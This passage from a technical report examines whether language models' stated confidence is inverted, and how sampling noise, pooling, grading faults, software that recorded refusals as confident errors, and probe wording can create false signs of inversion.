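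| Weakly inverted | 85% | 95% | 0 / 60 / 40 | 0 / 8 / 92 |
| Uninformative, keeps half | 50% | 50% | 2 / 46 / 51 | 3 / 45 / 52 |
| Uninformative, keeps most | 80% | 80% | 3 / 95 / 2 | 2 / 95 / 3 |
| Weakly useful | 90% | 75% | 77 / 23 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |

The screen always catches a strong inversion but misses a weak one in 60% of tests with 40 errors. A model that keeps 95% of its errors withdraws two out of 40 on average, which is typically enough to bring the lower limit of RBS below zero. The screen flags the model when the model withdraws one or none, which has a probability of about 40%. The screen never called the weakly inverted policy Valid, so it is more likely to miss an inversion than to certify an inverted signal as useful.

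The uninformative policy that keeps half of all answers, right or wrong, has no inversion, but it is classified as Invalid about half the time because its withdrawn-correct rate is right at the 0.50 threshold.

Verdicts on real models are often unstable. Cacioli applied the screen to the 20 models that had answered the keep-or-withdraw battery, using 452 questions per model. He then repeated the screen on 1,000 random halves of each model's questions. Only six of the 20 models got their original verdict in at least 90% of the halves. Gemma 3 1B got its original verdict in 27% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 49%.

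This test understates the stability of the full screen, because each half has only 226 questions and half the errors. A verdict can also change without the direction of confidence reversing. Gemma 3 1B was Valid with an RBS interval of −0.20 to −0.01, and a slightly wider interval would include zero and make it Indeterminate. Models far from every boundary get stable verdicts. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) applied an earlier version of the screen to seven small models that stated a confidence of 95 or more on an average of 92% of their answers. All seven got the same verdict in both halves of the data.

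### Repeated trials on the same questions

Asking each question several times produces more errors but not necessarily more evidence. A model that confidently gives Sydney as Australia's capital will probably do so again when the evaluator rewords the question, so the second error adds little information.

If an evaluator asks each question m times, and ρ is the correlation between repeats, n errors carry roughly as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent errors. For example, if a model fails the same 20 questions five times each and ρ is 0.8, its 100 errors are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 100 were independent would be about half as wide as it should be.

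When trials repeat the same case, there can be fewer independent errors than the raw count suggests. The medical study presented each of 45 invented patient cases in three prompt formats. Among the 108 trials with a correct diagnosis, GPT-4.1 nano made seven errors, five in one experimental condition and two in another. Each condition had three cases, so the seven errors came from at most five cases. The study's regressions used standard errors that account for trials sharing a case. An evaluator can do the same for AUROC or RBS by resampling whole questions, with all their repeats, in the bootstrap.

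Rerunning the same test shows how much a model's answers and confidence vary between runs, but only new questions can show whether a result extends beyond the original test. Cacioli reran Zhipu's model GLM-5 three months after its first run. On 98.5% of the 598 questions common to both runs, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, so most of the errors were the same ones. AUROC still rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

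### Testing many models at once

A 95% interval for an uninformative signal falls entirely on the wrong side of chance in about 2.5% of tests. An evaluator who tests 20 uninformative models therefore has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparently significant inversion. With 110 uninformative combinations of model and benchmark, about three inversions would appear by luck.

In the battery, DeepSeek-R1 bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers, a difference with a p-value of 0.036. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but in a set of 20 models with uninformative bets, the smallest p-value would be this low about half the time. Cacioli also combined R1's bets with its keep-or-withdraw decisions into a single scale, which gave an AUROC of 0.319 with an interval of 0.22 to 0.50. R1 may well tend to bet more often on its errors than on its correct answers,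 but six errors are too few to establish that.

Holm's correction is a simple remedy. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With 20 models, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0025. Retesting the suspected model on new questions is better because it also gives an unbiased estimate of the size of the inversion, whereas luck tends to exaggerate the most extreme of many results.

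The same caution applies to subsets of one model's data. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B had an AUROC below 0.5 in one low-light condition and a perfect 1.00 in two conditions with compressed images. Each of the 19 conditions had only about 100 images, and the two perfect scores came from a few errors, so neither extreme is strong evidence about the model.

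### Pooling questions that differ in difficulty

Pooling easy and hard questions can misleadingly reverse the sign of RBS, even in an unlimited sample, if the model is generally more confident on the hard ones. Pooling several models can have the same effect. In this invented example, a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions.

| | Correct answers kept | Errors kept | RBS |
|---|---|---|---|
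| History | 45 of 90 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | −0.10 |
| Law | 36 of 40 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | −0.10 |
| Both | 81 of 130 (62%) | 52 of 70 (74%) | +0.12 |

Within each subject, the model keeps correct answers more often than errors. But most of its errors are in law, where it keeps nearly every answer, and most of its correct answers are in history, where it withdraws half its answers. When the two subjects are pooled, the signal is inverted, and the model keeps errors more often than correct answers. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

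The pooled figure still accurately describes what would happen in use. A system that released only the kept answers from both subjects would be right 61% of the time, compared with 65% if it released everything. However, the cause is a difference in confidence between subjects, and a separate threshold for each subject might fix it. To find out whether the model can recognize its errors, the evaluator should compute the index within each subject and average the results, or count only pairs of answers from the same subject.

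The strongest published claim of inversion is based on the low AUROC values from Mason and Anand. The correct answers came from factual questions and the errors were fabrications, so the comparison can't show whether, among questions of one kind, the models would be more confident in their errors. It does show that the models' confidence would badly mislead a user who faced such a mixture.

### How common inversion is

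Well-supported inversion is rare in the available data. None of the 20 battery models had an RBS interval above zero. DeepSeek-R1 made too few errors for Cacioli to estimate RBS, and the estimates for the other 19 models were below zero. Fifteen of those 19 were rated Valid and four Indeterminate. R1 was rated Invalid because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which is blanket withdrawal. The highest upper limit among the 19 intervals was +0.04, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so anything more than a slight inversion is unlikely in these models on these questions.

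The 33-model atlas also found no clear inversion in stated confidence on MMLU. AUROC ranged from 0.498 to 0.806, and only the lowest value, for Gemma 3 1B, was below 0.5. Its interval of 0.487 to 0.508 includes chance, and the model stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions. Twenty of the models also answered a second sample of 500 MMLU questions, with AUROC between 0.500 and 0.837, and the models ranked similarly on both samples.

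Dividing the atlas by subject gives 198 combinations of model and subject group. Six have an AUROC below 0.5, and of these only the doubtful result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on natural science has an interval that excludes 0.5. Confidence was most informative on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). That ordering holds for the models as a group, but a single model's profile across subjects is too noisy to use, since profiles from two random halves of the questions typically had a correlation of only 0.16.

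The atlas also gives some reason to expect fewer inversions in newer models, though not always because they monitor themselves better. AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. The newer model got 83% of them right, but on the rest its average confidence was less than three points lower. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the older model's confident errors, but its average confidence on the rest was eight points lower, which looks like a real gain in self-assessment.

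Results for older models are more mixed. Cacioli reanalysed 110 model-benchmark combinations from *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024). Their AUROC averaged 0.607 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.89, so at least one was below 0.5. Cacioli doesn't list the combinations below 0.5 or give their intervals.

Whether 0.43 is a real inversion depends on which benchmark produced it. The smallest, ARC-Challenge, has 299 science questions. A model with uninformative confidence that got 80% of them right would usually score between about 0.42 and 0.58, so 0.43 could be luck. On Social IQa, which has 1,954 questions about everyday social situations, the range for such a model with 70% accuracy would be about 0.47 to 0.53, and 0.43 would be well outside it. An evaluator could settle the matter with the individual answers, which are available from Yang and colleagues, but would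 have to correct for 110 tests. Some of the weakest signals in this data set are uninformative rather than inverted. For example, the AUROC of Qwen1.5-7B averaged 0.501 and never exceeded 0.508 on any benchmark.

Other studies from 2026 mostly find higher confidence in correct answers than in errors, but the size of the difference varies widely. The seven small models that nearly always stated a confidence of 95 or more had AUROC values between 0.527 and 0.683 on trivia questions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered two question sets and later chose whether to commit to each answer. For every model and question set, the model declined to commit more often after an error than after a correct answer, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 in the medical study, where it made about six errors.

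*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026) reports some of the best results. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model. DeepSeek made only nine errors, too few to estimate its AUROC precisely, but 0.956 is more than four standard errors above 0.5, which rules out inversion.

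*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026) reports the clearest statistical exception, though a small one. It tested a language model that runs on the user's own device and found an AUROC of 0.471 for the model's stated confidence, with an interval of 0.456 to 0.485, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model's average confidence was 98.8, and an error outranked a correct answer in only about 53 of every 100 pairs, counting ties as half. The model is therefore better described as highly confident in almost all its answers than as having inverted confidence. The AUROC also pools open trivia questions with multiple-choice ones from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Slightly higher confidence on whichever set had more errors could push the pooled AUROC below 0.5.

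*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, with its negative correlations for three leading models, is another exception, and it used an unusual task.

The battery and the atlas cover models from April 2026 or earlier, so the low rate of inversion in them may not hold for later models. Checking for inversion will also get harder as accuracy improves. An evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to collect 30 errors from a model that gets one in every 100 wrong.

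## Checking whether the software produced the inversion

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the best-known example of inverted confidence for seven months of 2026, until Cacioli withdrew the results in November because they came from the way the evaluation software had recorded refusals. Cacioli's April papers had reported a correlation of −0.798 between keeping an answer and being right, and an RBS of +0.868. In the withdrawn results, a four-level scale that combined R1's keep-or-withdraw decisions with its bets had an AUROC of 0.031, and only 11.3% of the most confident tenth of its answers were correct, compared with 85% of all its answers.

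### How 71 refusals became confident errors

Cacioli's battery has six tasks. Five offer two options per question, and the software compares the model's choice with an answer key. The sixth has 72 free-text questions, such as one asking for the chemical formula for water. Before each question, the model chooses to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit.

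R1 declined 71 of the 72 questions. The software recorded "keep" and "bet" for each refusal and graded the missing answer as wrong, so R1 seemed to have made 71 errors with the highest possible confidence. Across all 20 models, 139 of 142 non-answers had the same two values.

The table below is a reconstruction from published totals and rates, not a copy of a published table.

| | April data: correct | April data: wrong | Five keyed tasks: correct | Five keyed tasks: wrong |
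|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 24 | 71 | 24 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 423 | 6 | 422 | 6 |
| Total | 447 | 77 | 446 | 6 |

The counts reproduce both published correlations:

April: (24 × 6 − 71 × 423)/√(95 × 429 × 447 × 77) = −0.798

Corrected: (24 × 6 − 0 × 422)/√(24 × 428 × 446 × 6) = +0.027

The two versions differ only by the free-text task, which contributed the 71 refusals and one correct answer that R1 withdrew. Cacioli's original battery paper gives R1 a score of 0.253 on that task. Scoring each of the 71 refusals at 0.25 and one correct answer with a hint at 0.5 gives the same result, (71 × 0.25 + 0.5)/72 = 0.253. So the task score counted the refusals as refusals, while the confidence analysis counted them as errors. The same paper described R1 as a case of blanket withdrawal.

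That description fits the corrected data, in which R1 withdrew 422 of its 446 correct answers (95%). It also withdrew all six of its errors, but a model that withdrew 95% of its answers regardless of whether they were correct would do that about 72% of the time.

R1 withdrew all six of its errors, which is enough to reject the April result. If it kept 71 of every 77 errors, the chance of it withdrawing all six would be less than one in a million. Six errors are too few to rule out a milder inversion, though. R1 kept only 5% of its correct answers, and the 95% interval for its kept-error rate runs from 0 to 39%, so it may still keep errors more often than correct answers.

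### What remains of the R1 result

R1's bets still lean the wrong way, covering five of its six errors but only 39% of its correct answers (p = 0.036). This second reconstruction, from the corrected totals, combines both decisions:

| R1's decisions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and bet | 6 | 0 |
| Keep, no bet | 18 | 0 |
| Withdraw but bet | 166 | 5 |
| Withdraw, no bet | 256 | 1 |

If the rows run from most to least confident, the correct answer ranks higher than the wrong one in 310 of the 2,676 pairs and ties in 1,086. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (310 + 543)/2,676 = 0.319, which matches the published value (interval 0.22 to 0.50). Putting the 71 refusals back in the top row lowers AUROC to the withdrawn value of 0.031.

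The p-value depends heavily on single decisions. If R1 had bet on four errors instead of five, it would be about 0.2. All six errors also seem to come from one task, which includes judging whether claims are true or false, because R1 got a perfect score on the other four keyed tasks. If R1 bet more often on that task, pooling the tasks could have produced the apparent inversion, as in the history and law example. Comparing R1's bets on correct answers and errors within that task would test this.

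The bets don't establish an inversion, and R1's stated confidence on MMLU is higher for its correct answers than for its errors. The bets are worth retesting on harder questions, where R1 would make more errors.

### Why the April checks missed the fault

The gap between models with Invalid and Valid signals remained in both of the April papers' robustness checks. One check split the questions randomly into halves, and the other left out one model at a time.

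A random half of R1's April data contains about 35 of the false errors and three real ones, so R1 looks just as inverted in either half. The split-half check also reused verdicts from the full data instead of screening each half separately. Leaving out another model does not change R1's records, and a run without R1 tests only the remaining models.

Both checks can show whether a result depends on a lucky sample, but the recording fault was present in every sample. Leaving out one task at a time would have exposed it, because R1's correlation changes from −0.798 to +0.027 without the free-text task. Reading ten randomly chosen R1 errors would also have exposed it, because about nine would have been refusals.

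### Refusals and default values

An audit should start with non-answers, because the evaluator has to remove them before checking any grades. Their effect depends on what the software records in place of the missing confidence. Suppose a model gives 400 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, keeps half of each, and refuses 20 more questions. RBS rises from zero to +0.08 if the software records the refusals as kept errors, and falls to −0.08 if it records them as withdrawn errors. The second result makes an uninformative signal look useful. Signs of this problem are identical confidence values on every refusal and errors that cluster in one task. The evaluator should exclude refusals and report how many there were, since a refusal contains no judgement about an answer.

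Default confidence values can also distort the results. In the 33-model atlas, the software recorded a confidence of 50 if it found no number in a response. Cacioli found that this happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The first version of the atlas gave the model an AUROC of 0.530 and described it as a distinct type of monitoring failure. The model's AUROC was 0.800 on its 518 usable responses.

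The drop is roughly the size expected. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not the software found a number, so the software set confidence to 50 for about two-thirds of the correct answers and about two-thirds of the errors. If all the model's real confidence values were above 50, the mixture of real values and defaults would have an AUROC of about 0.53. Defaults that are equally common among right and wrong answers can move AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it.

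A default value usually appears as a spike in a histogram of the scores. The raw responses can then confirm that the value is a default. They did in this case, because none of GPT-oss-120B's responses gave a confidence of 50.

Software can also extract a confidence that the model did state, but from the wrong part of the response. DeepSeek-R1's responses include its reasoning, and on 82 atlas questions the software took a provisional confidence from that reasoning, which differed from the final confidence. This made little difference to AUROC, which was 0.769 with the provisional values and 0.766 with the final ones.

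### Faulty grading

The grader for the battery's free-text task compared strings, and 83 of the 168 answers it scored as errors were correct. If these mislabeled answers have the same confidence as other correct answers, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. With half the scored errors actually correct, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as about 0.65.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for grades that flip at random with probability p:

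measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

By this formula, a perfect confidence signal scores 0.90 if 10% of grades are wrong, the same figure that *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives. But the formula is exact only when half the answers are correct. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Flipping 10% of the grades leaves 90 real errors marked wrong and also marks 90 correct answers wrong, so a perfect signal scores only 0.74. Wrong grades therefore lower the score most in tests of accurate models, which have few real errors to outweigh the correct answers marked wrong.

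Random grading faults can't reverse the sign of the relationship between confidence and correctness if they affect fewer than half the grades. But Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that faults correlated with confidence can. For example, a model might answer in a full sentence when it is sure and in one word when it isn't. A grader that requires an exact match would reject the full sentences, so correct answers given with high confidence would be counted as errors.

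Their experiments show how strong such a link can be. They compared eight ways of measuring uncertainty, using seven grading methods on four models and four question sets. Some of the word-overlap grading methods favour short answers. Under those methods, answer length was a competitive measure of uncertainty, but it ranked last when another language model did the grading. The shared link to length made a weak signal look useful under the methods that favour short answers, and a link in the opposite direction would make such a signal look inverted.

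A mismatch between the prompt and the grader can cause even larger faults. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found one in their own software. They had asked five small models to reason step by step through multiple-choice science questions. The software marked a response correct only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter. Measured accuracy averaged 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It rose to 76% when they searched the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer: C".

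The software also used one rule to find the letter whose probability served as the model's confidence and another to find the letter to grade. On long responses the two rules could pick different letters, pairing the confidence in one answer with the grade of another. It is hard to predict whether this would make confidence look more or less inverted, so evaluators should extract the answer once and use it for both confidence and grading.

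Accuracy below the level of guessing is an obvious sign of a grading fault, but most faults are less visible. The most reliable check is for a person to regrade every answer scored as wrong and a sample of those scored as correct. If there are too many errors to read, a language model can help. Santilli and colleagues had people judge 450 responses, and of the grading methods compared, language-model graders agreed with them best. The grader shouldn't be the model under test, because its grading mistakes may correlate with its confidence. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several graders, since AUROC can vary with the choice of a single grader by a standard deviation of up to 0.04. An AUROC of 0.47 from one grader might therefore be below 0.5 only because of which grader was used.

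### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key makes the same correct answer count as wrong on every run, so rerunning the test doesn't help. Such errors can push the measured AUROC below 0.5 if they fall on questions that the model finds easy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, with a confidence of 70 on each. The key is wrong on 20 other questions, which the model answers correctly with a confidence of 99. Of the remaining 970 correct answers, 40% have a confidence of 99 and the rest have 90. The true AUROC is 1, because every real error has lower confidence than every correct answer. But the faulty key raises the number of apparent errors from 10 to 30, and the measured AUROC is 0.47.

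Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for faults tied to particular questions, but it would miss this case because it assumes that a misgraded answer and a properly graded one are equally likely to have the higher confidence. Here the misgraded answers have unusually high confidence.

To find wrong answer keys, the evaluator can list the questions on which several strong models confidently give the same answer and the key marks it wrong. On some of these questions the key will be right and the models will be wrong, so someone has to check each one against a reliable source.

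### Reversed labels

Swapping the high and low confidence labels changes AUROC to one minus its true value, so a useful signal with an AUROC of 0.75 scores 0.25. This is easy to do by accident because many papers score uncertainty instead of confidence. Santilli and colleagues define AUROC as the chance that a correct answer has a lower score than an error, which is right for uncertainty. Entering confidence scores into the same formula makes every useful signal look inverted. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe AUROC as the chance that the correct answer ranks higher on the uncertainty score, which, read literally, is the reverse of their own equation.

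If nearly every model in a test looks inverted, reversed labels are a likely cause. Reversing the correctness labels also changes accuracy, for example from 90% to 10%, but reversing the confidence labels does not. A quick check is to run the software on invented records, such as ten correct answers with confidence 90 and ten errors with confidence 60, which should give an AUROC of exactly 1.

### Parse failures that depend on correctness

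Software can also fail to parse a model's confidence at different rates for correct and incorrect answers. In seven small models' answers to trivia questions, Cacioli found parse failures on 18.8% of correct trials and 10.1% of incorrect ones.

Filling those gaps with a low default value could create an inversion. If real confidence is uninformative and the default is below every real value, then

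AUROC = ½ × (1 + failure rate on errors − failure rate on correct answers)

With these failure rates, AUROC would be 0.46. A default above every real value would give 0.54 instead.

Dropping the unreadable responses is safer, but it can still mislead if the model's confidence affects which responses are unreadable. Suppose a model gives 400 correct answers, 300 with a confidence of 95 and 100 with a confidence of 60. It also makes 100 errors, 40 with a confidence of 95 and 60 with a confidence of 60. Its AUROC is 0.675. Now suppose that on 50 of the less confident errors the model writes "I'm not sure" instead of a number, and the software drops them. Of the 50 remaining errors, 40 have a confidence of 95, and AUROC falls to 0.475.

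An evaluator can test how much the missing confidences matter by replacing them with extreme values. In the example, setting all 50 to 0 gives an AUROC of 0.74 and setting them to 100 gives 0.24, so the readable responses alone can't show whether confidence is inverted. If both AUROCs fall on the same side of 0.5, parse failures can't explain the direction.

The share of responses from which software fails to read a confidence can vary sharply by model and prompt, so an overall average may hide the problem. Under one wording of the question, Karmakar and Chatterjee's software could read a confidence from fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's responses on three of five question sets. Under three other wordings, it could read one from at least 80% of responses in 12 of the 15 combinations of wording and question set. In Cacioli's trivia study, a prompt with ten verbal confidence categories produced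 readable responses at least 96% of the time for five models, but only 13.5% of the time (71 responses) for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other 453 responses could have changed whether that model appeared more confident in its errors or in its correct answers.

### What the battery data cannot settle

Even the corrected R1 result has been only partly audited. For the five keyed tasks, Cacioli released the answer key but not the text of the models' responses, so other researchers can't check for refusals or misread decisions.

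The fault from the free-text task doesn't seem to affect R1's keyed data. A refusal recorded as "keep" and graded as wrong would appear among the kept errors, and R1 has none. But software could still have caused R1's blanket withdrawal. In the atlas, the software sometimes took R1's confidence from its reasoning. If the battery's software also took the word "withdraw" from R1's reasoning, it could have recorded withdrawals that R1 didn't finally choose. There is no evidence that this happened, but only checking the raw responses could rule it out.

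The uncertainty is greater for models that keep nearly every answer. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen 80B kept 26 of its 27 errors, and any of those 26 could be a refusal that the software recorded as "keep".

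## Checking whether the question put to the model produced it

After ruling out software faults, the evaluator next checks the question used to measure the model's confidence. The model may have usable information about which of its answers are right, but the question may fail to elicit that information or may produce confidence scores that reverse it. In that case, a different question would remove the inversion without any change to the model.

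There is good evidence that the methods used to measure a model's confidence lose information. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared several confidence measures on the same conversations. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, close to uninformative, while token probabilities and a true-or-false question about the answer both scored about 0.85. After a user tried to persuade the model, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.729 and that of token probabilities fell to 0.630. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models form an estimate of confidence while writing an answer, before being asked for a rating. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) notes that models often fail to put such signals into words reliably.

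But losing information only moves AUROC towards 0.5. To push it below 0.5, the probe has to reverse the signal on at least some answers. The model might read the scale backwards, miss a negation, take "confidence" to mean something else, or respond to payoffs that reward withdrawal. The timing of the question might also matter. There are few documented reversals from any of these causes.

### Models that look different under another probe

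The largest differences between probes come from the 20 models that took Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw battery and also stated a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions.

| Model | Keep-or-withdraw battery | AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of correct answers | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept 23 of 24 errors | 0.765 |
| Qwen 80B Thinking | Kept 26 of 27 errors | 0.745 |
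| Gemma 3 27B | Valid | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Valid | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Valid | 0.498 |

R1's decisions to keep or withdraw its answers were useless for filtering out errors, yet its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well. The Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the two results was −0.07, so a model's result on one test did not predict its result on the other.

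With only 20 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.4, so a moderate link is still possible. Noise in the battery would also hide one. The MMLU results were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between AUROC values from two different samples of questions.

The tasks differed as well as the probes. The battery has two-option questions on topics such as the meaning of invented words, while MMLU has four-option exam questions. R1's AUROC on MMLU therefore doesn't show that it could have flagged its six errors on the battery. To separate the effect of the probe from that of the task, an evaluator would need to use both probes on the same answers. One battery task may already do this. In the sample question in Cacioli's description of that task, the model rates its confidence in a true-or-false judgement from 1 to 5, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw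 the judgement.

R1's bets are more direct evidence that the word "withdraw" caused trouble. On 37% of its correct answers, R1 withdrew the answer and also bet that it was correct. If withdrawing an answer reflected low confidence in it, R1 would not also have bet that it was correct. Only Gemma 3 1B came near that rate, so most models used the two choices more consistently.

A probe's wording can affect the result even when the tasks stay the same and every probe asks for a number. Yang and colleagues had tried 17 prompting methods on their 110 combinations of model and benchmark. When Cacioli applied the screen at a cut point of 90, the share of Invalid combinations ranged from 19% to 60%, depending on the method. These figures don't measure how often confidence was inverted, because a signal can be Invalid without being inverted.

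### Scales read in the wrong direction

A model might use 1 as the most certain rating because first place is usually best, or use 0 as the least certain rating even when a label defines it as certain. If it did so on every question, the effect would be the same as reversing the labels in the software.

Dai and Wang reversed the labels on the confidence scale for GPT-5.2, telling it that the bottom meant certainty and the top meant no confidence. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on MMLU fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. This suggests that GPT-5.2 followed the new labels but doesn't prove it, because Dai and Wang defined both quantities by correctness. If the model's confidence had become inverted, both could have been negative and their ratio still positive. An AUROC for the reversed scale would show whether this happened.

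*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test for models that grade text. This version reverses only the meanings of the scores, so the number that meant the best summary on a five-point scale now means the worst. The same design would work for confidence.

Models sometimes misread part of a scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), five models scored texts on scales that differed in format, range or sign. Changing the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. On toxicity scales that included negative numbers, the models seemed to read 0 as "not toxic", and they rated many more texts as highly toxic than on scales without negative numbers. A model could similarly misread a confidence scale from −10 to 10 by taking 0 to mean no confidence. That would distort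 calibration but would not by itself reverse the ranking of answers by confidence.

Dai and Wang's main experiments show that the design of a confidence scale can matter a lot without inverting confidence. They gave models questions from MMLU, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, and changed only the instruction about confidence. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when they varied the number of steps on the scale, so changes in meta-d′ reflected the confidence reports.

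| Scale | Average meta-d′ across seven models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 |

The 0–20 scale worked best for every model, though its advantage over the 0–100 scale was small. This may be partly because it has fewer of the round numbers that models favour. For two open models, multiples of five accounted for more than 92% of the probability on the most likely number tokens with the 0–100 scale, but less than 70% with the 0–20 scale.

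Unusual ranges caused more problems. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept giving numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were clearly outside the permitted range. The lowest average meta-d′ for any model on any scale was still 0.78, well above zero. A poorly chosen scale can therefore plausibly explain weak confidence signals but is unlikely to explain inverted ones, at least in these models.

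### Negated questions

Some evaluators ask for the chance that an answer is wrong and subtract the reply from 100. If the model instead gives the chance that the answer is right, a confidence of 95 is recorded as 5.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested this on fixed answers. The DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet models first gave the probability that each of their 99 trivia answers was correct. The evaluators then asked about the same answers in two other ways, once by paraphrasing the question and once by asking for the probability that the answer was incorrect.

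| Model and new question | Average change in score | Scores that changed by at least 0.2 | Scores that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek, chance of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Sonnet, paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Sonnet, chance of being wrong | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

Overlooking the negation would change almost any score by more than 0.2, except those near 0.5, so DeepSeek could have made that mistake on only about four questions and Sonnet on about seven. The paraphrase changed DeepSeek's scores more than the negation did. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 under the two new questions, but Sonnet made only eight errors, so these differences could easily be due to chance. A system that releases answers scoring above 0.8 would still have treated 4% to 9% of them differently because of the wording.

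Occasional misreading rarely causes an inversion. If a model's confidence is always above 50 and it misses the negation at random, AUROC follows the formula for randomly flipped grades, so a useful signal becomes inverted only if the model misses more than half of the negations. Misreading does more harm when it is concentrated on correct answers. If the true AUROC is 0.60 and the model misses the negation on 20% of correct answers but on no errors, the measured AUROC is 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. A histogram of the scores would show the misreadings as a second cluster near 5, in addition to the usual one near 95.

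Yes-or-no questions are more vulnerable to the effects of wording. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether an action was wise, then used three reversed wordings, such as whether it was unwise or a mistake. Seven models kept the same general stance under all three. Five of them called the action wise on 19% to 36% of questions and agreed that it was unwise or a mistake on 75% to 90%. But three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched from cautious to permissive under every reversed wording, so their apparent caution seems to have been a preference for answering "no".

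A model that tends to answer "no" would reject most of its answers when asked "Is this answer right?" and accept most of them when asked "Is this answer wrong?" Its confidence in most of its answers would therefore appear low with the first question and high with the second. This tendency would invert the model's confidence only if it affected right and wrong answers differently.

### Other meanings of "confidence"

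*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, rather than its chance of being right. Four models rated their confidence in their answers before being told that they would have to commit to each one or abstain. On a scale with ten labelled levels, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed little or no such gap in most cases.

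The study then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. So readiness to commit can explain why stated confidence is a weak predictor of correctness. It would explain an inversion only if a model were more ready to commit to its errors than to its correct answers, and none of the four models did so on either question set.

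Confidence could also reflect difficulty or effort. In Cacioli's trivia study, one small reasoning model stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, with a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. If longer reasoning also made answers more accurate, the model would state low confidence in correct answers it reached after long reasoning and high confidence in errors it made after short reasoning. This could produce inversion, but it has not been documented.

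An evaluator can test for such confusion by asking the model to rate difficulty and confidence separately. If stated confidence rises with rated difficulty, the model may be mixing them up. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) collected several separate self-ratings, including understanding and confidence. When it replaced the numbers from 1 to 10 with ten phrases, the ratings related to competence hardly changed, so not every change of format has a large effect.

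### Payoffs that reward withdrawal

A keep-or-withdraw choice depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on confidence. Suppose keeping a correct answer earns 1 point, keeping an error costs k points, and withdrawing earns w points. A model that wants the most points should keep an answer only if its chance of being right is above

(w + k)/(1 + k)

If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses nine, and withdrawing earns nothing, keeping an answer raises the expected score only when its probability of being correct is above 0.90. A cautious model could therefore reasonably withdraw many correct answers.

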